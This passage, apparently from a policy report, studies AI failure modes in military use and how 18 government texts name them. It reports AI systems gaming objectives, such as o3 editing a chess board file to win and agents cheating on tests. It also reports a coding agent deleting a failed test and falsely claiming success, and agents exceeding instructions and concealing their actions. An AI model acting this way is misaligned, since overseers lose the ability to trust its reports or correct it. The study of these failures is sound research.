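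Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

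Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. According to Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, one or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) in 95% as well. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

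All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases resulted from a rule Payne built into the game. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. Those two cases don't show that a model chose all-out war, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action in both.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Testers who tried only the open-ended games would have thought it too cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

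#### A benchmark with different results

Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI released a larger test in December 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

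Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios. The share of answers that included a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in this test but often chose it in Payne's games.

Part of this gap arises because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent who kept pressuring them and could win or lose, whereas models in the benchmark gave a single recommendation.

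The benchmark's consistency results are more worrying for a headquarters. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same software the same question, and only one would see a nuclear threat recommended. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

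The same data are relevant to unintended bias. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and in 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. They cite an earlier evaluation, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia.

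#### Objections to the simulations

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data on language models, not on the people who still make the decisions in real crises. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts they express in private rarely reach the training data.

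This explains why a model might give aggressive advice, but it doesn't make the advice less aggressive. The objection is stronger against predictions of what a government would do. None of these tests includes the commander who receives the advice and might well reject it, as West Point cadets often rejected correct advice. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with people as future work. Their benchmark also lacks a human baseline, so nobody knows how often experts would choose a nuclear threat in the same scenarios.

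League and Dawson raise a different objection, suggesting that the design of earlier games may have caused the escalation. In their nuclear game, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, though, and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

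If they are right, the finding is only partly reassuring, because armed forces routinely give their planning staff explicit objectives. An instruction to settle a dispute on favourable terms leaves out "without a nuclear war", which any human officer would take for granted. Escalation would then result from goal misspecification, and a tester who looked for only one of these two failures could miss the cause.

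Matlin (2026) concludes in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures, as a stress test does, but that a good result cannot show that the model is safe to use for planning or in a crisis.

### Meeting the objective and defeating its purpose

A chess experiment by Palisade Research, described in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), gives a simple example of goal misspecification. The researchers told OpenAI's o3 to win against Stockfish, a chess program it could not beat. The model never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it interfered with the game's software, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

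The researchers told the agent to win but did not add "by legal moves", which a human player would have assumed, so altering the board counted as a win. An army that told an agent to win a simulated supply exercise could get a similar result if the agent could edit the simulation's fuel records.

Reward hacking is when a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. Gray Swan's tracker reports how often 20 models do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

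A model's developer is only a rough guide to how often it cheats. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A headquarters that switched models could unknowingly raise or lower its exposure to this failure several-fold. The low rates at the top of the list suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

#### Cheating on tests and at work

A low rate on one test doesn't show that a failure is rare, since results vary with the task and with how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each of the 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for the answer. When models weren't warned against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. The average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

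Earlier audits of the same kind of task had found far less. Kouremetis cites a figure of 0.3% from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST cautions that its figures cover what its tools detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

In military testing, an evaluator who recorded only the pass rate would overestimate what these models can do. Officers who, like the cadets, trust a system more because it has been tested could then trust these models too much.

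Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. With the strictest warning, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning than before. A commander's order to an AI agent is also an instruction in words, so it may have similar limits.

The behaviour also occurs in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A maintenance officer who received a similar false report of completed work on an aircraft would have no reason to inspect the aircraft.

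Agents that work in groups can learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem, the share that cheated was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

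These numbers are relevant to projects such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, but Vaid's experiments don't reproduce a military team. Software in a headquarters could keep agents from seeing each other's rejected work, and the results suggest this would be worthwhile.

#### What carries over to military systems

The strongest reason to take these rates seriously is that models much like the ones tested will draft military plans and reports through GenAI.mil. The same company's model may still behave differently with military data, tools and instructions, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately.

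The results don't carry over to every kind of military AI. A classifier that sorts sonar recordings, for example, can't edit files or falsify a report. Its objective can still be badly chosen, but these tests would not reveal that.

Gray Swan also measured behaviour on ordinary tasks, where less is at stake than in military use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. This is plausible, but a model might be more careful when lives are at risk. It might also be less careful under pressure, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's games with deadlines.

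### Loss of control

There is also evidence, mostly from outside the armed forces, of agents acting against their instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly contrary to what their users wanted. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation in 2026 also found that agents took unauthorised actions online.

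Known incidents show that systems acting on aims of their own are no longer purely hypothetical. In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its instructions and took some step to conceal its actions, which would make it harder for an operator to know when to use an off switch. A list of known incidents can't show how often such behaviour occurs, and this one doesn't show that any military system has escaped its operators' control.

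## What the pattern says about governments' threat models

In tests, AI agents often meet an objective in ways that defeat its purpose, yet none of the 18 documents names that failure. Five explanations could account for this omission and the others. Governments may see AI as only a tool, negotiators may cut whatever some delegation dislikes, or drafters may be reusing wording from weapons safety and law. Other documents may cover the missing risks, or the texts may lag behind the technology. Each explanation predicts which failures or texts should differ from the rest, so comparing the documents can test it, though not decisively, because there are only 18 and they are of several kinds.

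### AI as a tool

Governments may think of AI as equipment, which does harm when its users are careless or an enemy interferes with it. If so, training, clear responsibility and security are sensible remedies, and the texts mostly prescribe these. This view would also explain why no text clearly describes a system that resists an order to stop.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons provide some direct evidence. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the August and September session, records a dispute over a sentence about making civilians "the object of an attack by" such weapons. The American delegate objected that weapons are not persons and so have no object of attack, and proposed "by means of" instead. The British delegation agreed. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft on lethal autonomous weapons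 systems, similarly affirms that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines".

However, these statements assign responsibility without describing how machines behave. A government can hold a commander responsible for an AI agent and still expect that the agent might work around an order.

Twelve documents name unintended bias, which usually comes from a system's data or design, while nine name adversarial manipulation and only two name automation bias. These counts are evidence against the idea that governments worry mainly about users and enemies. If they did, we would expect the documents to name automation bias and adversarial manipulation more often than faults in data or design. The explanation could be widened to include careless designers, but then we would also expect the documents to name badly chosen objectives, because choosing one is as much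 a designer's mistake as collecting skewed data.

### What negotiators can agree on

A text that needs dozens of endorsements may keep only what every delegation accepts. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) calls the principles in the second REAIM text the "lowest common denominator", and about 30 of the governments at the summit still did not endorse them. Kenneth Payne, who later ran the nuclear games between language models, said at the summit that people discussing norms easily pick "the low-hanging fruit" but rarely get much further. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defended the slow pace, warning that many countries might not engage if the process went "too fast, too soon".

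If negotiation explains the omissions, a government writing alone should name more failures. On average, governments writing alone name fewer.

| Texts | Number | Failures named, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated among states | 7 | 3.6 |
| The same, without UN resolution 80/23 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Issued by one state | 11 | 2.4 |
| States' replies to the UN, 2025 | 31 | 2.4 |

The second row leaves out the resolution on AI in nuclear command because it passed by majority vote, so its supporters could outvote the nuclear-armed states. The resolution names six failures, more than any other document, as the negotiation explanation would predict. The last two rows overlap, since both include China's and Russia's replies. Without any Chinese or Russian papers, the single-state average rises to 3.1, still slightly below the average for negotiated texts.

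One reason may be that negotiation can add risks to a text as well as remove them. A delegation can insist on including its own concern, and the others have little reason to resist a warning that does them no harm. The US Political Declaration gained a mention of automation bias during negotiations and lost its nuclear clause. Depp attributes most of the other changes to "haggling over individual words".

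Agreement is harder to reach in the GGE on LAWS in Geneva, which works by consensus and includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. Its draft still names both unintended bias and automation bias, though this agreement is provisional until the whole text is settled.

Much of the argument in the 2026 session was about duties. Russia wanted to delete a paragraph requiring states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, a requirement it considered interference in domestic affairs. It also objected to requirements for predictability, traceability and explainability unless the group defined those terms. Pakistan replied that a person can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that investigators need traceability and explainability afterwards.

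Negotiation therefore seems to explain why remedies are weak better than why risks are missing, although the nuclear clause is an important exception. It cannot explain why governments omit wrong objectives, because none of the 31 that wrote to the UN clearly named that failure, even though no other delegation could have removed it from their replies.

### Wording from weapons safety and law

Safety engineers and weapons lawyers normally start from a specified function. Engineers ask whether the weapon performs it reliably, and lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is lawful. These questions may not reveal that the specification differs from what the commander wanted. A drafter who borrows from these fields will probably list jamming, coding errors and bad weather, but omit systems that cause harm while doing exactly what their specifications require.

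If this explanation is right, texts closest to weapons review should name departures from a specification, and texts with other origins should come nearer to naming wrong objectives. The texts fit this prediction fairly well. All twelve causes of failure in the US weapons directive are things that stop a weapon working as intended. Britain's JSP 936 draws on machine-learning engineering, and the presidential memorandum of 2026 uses "steerability", a term common among AI developers. Both imply goal misspecification. But the 2023 version of the weapons directive also implies it, though on a narrower basis, so the texts don't divide neatly by origin.

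Under the Geneva draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". Suppose an army sends a munition to attack radar vehicles, and the munition learns in flight that fuel trucks often park beside them. Under this clause, it must not add fuel trucks to its targets on its own. That would prevent one way a system can acquire the wrong objective. But if the original parameters mistakenly covered every vehicle with a radar, including a weather service's van, fixing them would preserve the mistake.

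Like the Political Declaration, the 2023 weapons directive inherited much of its wording. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the directive, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He also said "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" drove the release. People who revise a text because it is due for renewal have less reason to rethink its list of dangers than people responding to an accident.

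A focus on weapons law could also explain why some of the documents don't mention escalation. A legal review assesses whether a weapon's use would be lawful, not how a rival government might react to it. The Geneva draft doesn't mention escalation. Bruun and colleagues report that the Geneva talks concentrate on humanitarian law, and that many states welcomed consultations in New York in 2025 as a chance to discuss security problems such as proliferation.

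The emphasis on unintended bias probably came from civilian AI ethics, where nearly every set of national principles includes it. Bias has never been a central concern of weapons safety. The military texts therefore seem to combine ideas from both fields, and whether a system's objective is the right one hasn't received much attention in either.

### Risks covered in other documents

Governments have good reasons to leave some risks out of a public strategy. An enemy could exploit a list of weaknesses, and technical faults are better covered in a technical manual. Some risks may also be another institution's responsibility. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation at the UN between military and civilian AI. A new panel of 40 experts will assess AI's risks, but only for non-military uses. A diplomat might reasonably think that this panel should deal with the risk of AI systems that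 have aims of their own.

This division can leave a gap. If a general staff buys a planning agent from a commercial developer, its use of the agent falls outside the panel's mandate and probably outside the talks on autonomous weapons, which exclude most planning software. The UN's informal exchanges on military AI could cover it, but they have only just begun.

The public technical documents only partly support the idea that technical documents cover the risks strategies omit. JSP 936 is more detailed than Britain's strategy and comes closer to naming wrong objectives, but none of the technical rules names either wrong objectives or escalation.

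We can't check what classified documents contain, but the public texts offer a few clues. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy has a classified annex, which it mentions only as a source of "special initiatives" to speed up. The annex may also contain warnings, but nothing in the public text suggests that it does. The White House memorandum allows its standard testing methods to be published "where appropriate". If they are published and include a test for wrong objectives, this explanation would be much stronger.

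For now, secrecy is a poor explanation for the pattern. Governments would have most reason to hide weaknesses an enemy can exploit, such as vulnerability to spoofing and poisoned data, yet half of the documents name adversarial manipulation, at least in general terms. A general warning about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives would reveal nothing, because researchers already discuss that problem openly.

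### Texts that lag behind the technology

AI can change a lot within a year, while a declaration or directive may take several years to write or revise. At the 2024 summit, James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, described the field as "still in the problem-finding, not problem-solving, phase". Governments also seem less sure of their views on newer subjects. In 2024, 73 states gave the UN their views on autonomous weapons, but only 31 gave views on other military AI the next year. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons.

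If lag explains the omissions, later texts should name more failure modes. The six documents from before 2023 name an average of 3.0, the six from 2023 and 2024 name 3.2, and the six from 2025 and 2026 name 2.3. The last group ranges from none in the Chinese and Russian replies to six in the UN resolution, so its average depends heavily on which documents it includes.

Comparing successive versions of similar texts is fairer, and among these only the REAIM texts named more failures over time. The count for the US weapons directive stayed the same, while NATO's and China's each fell by one.

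But the 2026 REAIM text doesn't show whether lag or negotiation explains the earlier omissions. It was the latest of the three texts and the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed, so either the later date or the missing endorsements could explain why it names more failure modes. Both countries sent delegations to the summit, so they may have influenced the text without endorsing it. The drafters had a long expert report that their predecessors lacked, which could also explain the difference.

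The REAIM text's added call for measures against data poisoning is hard to attribute to American absence. The United States had listed spoofing and decoys in its own directive since 2012, so it had little reason to keep adversarial manipulation out of the earlier texts. Experts from Spain, the host country, may have had more influence. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Center warned at the summit about data poisoning.

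Lag is also a weak explanation for the omission of wrong objectives, because the Pentagon's own advisers wrote about them in 2019. A version of this explanation may still be right if officials act only once they see a danger in practice. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, attributes the American administration's more cautious turn in June 2026 partly to evidence of "rogue behavior by advanced AI models", which had got around limits their programmers set, but cites no official for this. If the account is right, the memorandum's demand for steerable and controllable AI is a delayed response to that behaviour. However, the memorandum never describes the behaviour, so an official who reads it won't learn what to look for.

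### What silence in a public text can show

Inherited wording is probably the best of the five explanations for the missing objective. But we cannot tell from a document alone whether its drafter copied a weapons lawyer's assumptions or believes that AI is only a tool, because both drafters would write much the same text.

Governments may also have concerns about military AI that they do not state publicly. China's papers on military AI name almost no failures, but Carnegie Council reports that Chinese representatives at the 2024 summit privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The Council warns against assuming that countries are unconcerned because they have not reached consensus.

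The United States is a similar case. Neither of its 2026 orders on military AI names automation bias. But about three months after the second order, a British delegate in Geneva praised an American proposal for clarifying how automation bias relates to accountability, according to a United Nations transcript of a later meeting in the same session. So at least some American officials still have the problem in mind.

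Governments also write for an audience. Just Security criticises loud public displays of AI adoption as "AI peacocking" and cites the January strategy as an example. A document meant to impress rivals and attract engineers is unlikely to say much about how the technology fails, whatever its authors think.

These are good reasons not to infer beliefs from omissions. Horowitz and Kahn are more confident, arguing that the REAIM texts highlight what countries "view as the critical concerns". That seems reasonable for the risks a text includes, but less so for those it leaves out.

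Even if officials privately worry about failures that their public texts omit, those texts still affect what armed forces do. The January strategy makes both fast delivery and objectivity a "primary procurement criterion" for AI models, so a company that wants a contract will prepare to meet both. It has much less reason to show that its model doesn't cheat on assigned tasks.

Directives have a similar effect on testing and training. Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 weapons directive inadequate, but still saw it as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having policies to guide the development, testing and fielding of these weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz told reporters that one aim was a "common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive requires. Many people, even inside the department, had wrongly believed that the directive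 banned certain kinds of weapons, according to Lawfare. If that belief discouraged anyone from proposing a weapon, the directive had an unintended effect on practice.

The documents are therefore better evidence of what organisations will look for than of what officials fear. What organisations look for may matter more to their threat models. Suppose a minister privately worries that a logistics agent will falsify its fuel reports to meet a target. If the test plan doesn't cover falsification, the testers will probably check that the reports arrive on time and in the right format, and approve the agent.

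An unpublished test plan can include more than a public directive requires, and officials can ignore what the directive does require. An omission from a public text is therefore a reason to ask for the test plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan has the same gap.

### When naming a risk is only a gesture

The opposite mistake is to give governments too much credit for naming a risk. A warning may change nothing if the government doesn't follow it with a remedy, testing or funding.

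A text's grade for naming a failure mode can be misleading about what the text does to address it. The 2026 REAIM text names loss of control but includes no off switch, test or funding. The American memorandum of the same year gets a lower grade because it only implies loss of control, but it does more on paper, since it orders standard testing methods and calls for a test range for national security AI.

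Funding is less certain, because the test range depends on money from Congress and the Pentagon has proposed deep cuts to its operational testing office. In Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary, Nguyen argues that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it". Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

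Vague standards also make it easy to claim success. Steene and Jenks explain that the Political Declaration asks states to "minimize" unintended bias because nobody could eliminate it. That is true, but without a threshold, a ministry could check one data set and declare the bias minimised. The Geneva draft has the same weakness, since it asks states to prevent and mitigate both unintended bias and automation bias "as much as possible".

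The January strategy treats delay very differently, with speed metrics, monthly reports and a board for waiving rules. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth as saying that barriers to work such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks". If metrics, deadlines and authority show what an organisation takes seriously, the strategy's threat model ranks slow adoption well above any technical failure.

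Even a gesture can be useful later, because it gives other governments wording to strengthen. Automation bias appeared in the Political Declaration in 2023 and in the Geneva draft two years later, although there is no proof that one led to the other. In the 2026 session, Ukraine proposed changing "should" to "must" in the paragraphs on automation bias and unintended bias. In the paragraph on unintended bias, Peru wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible", which would leave states about as much discretion as before.
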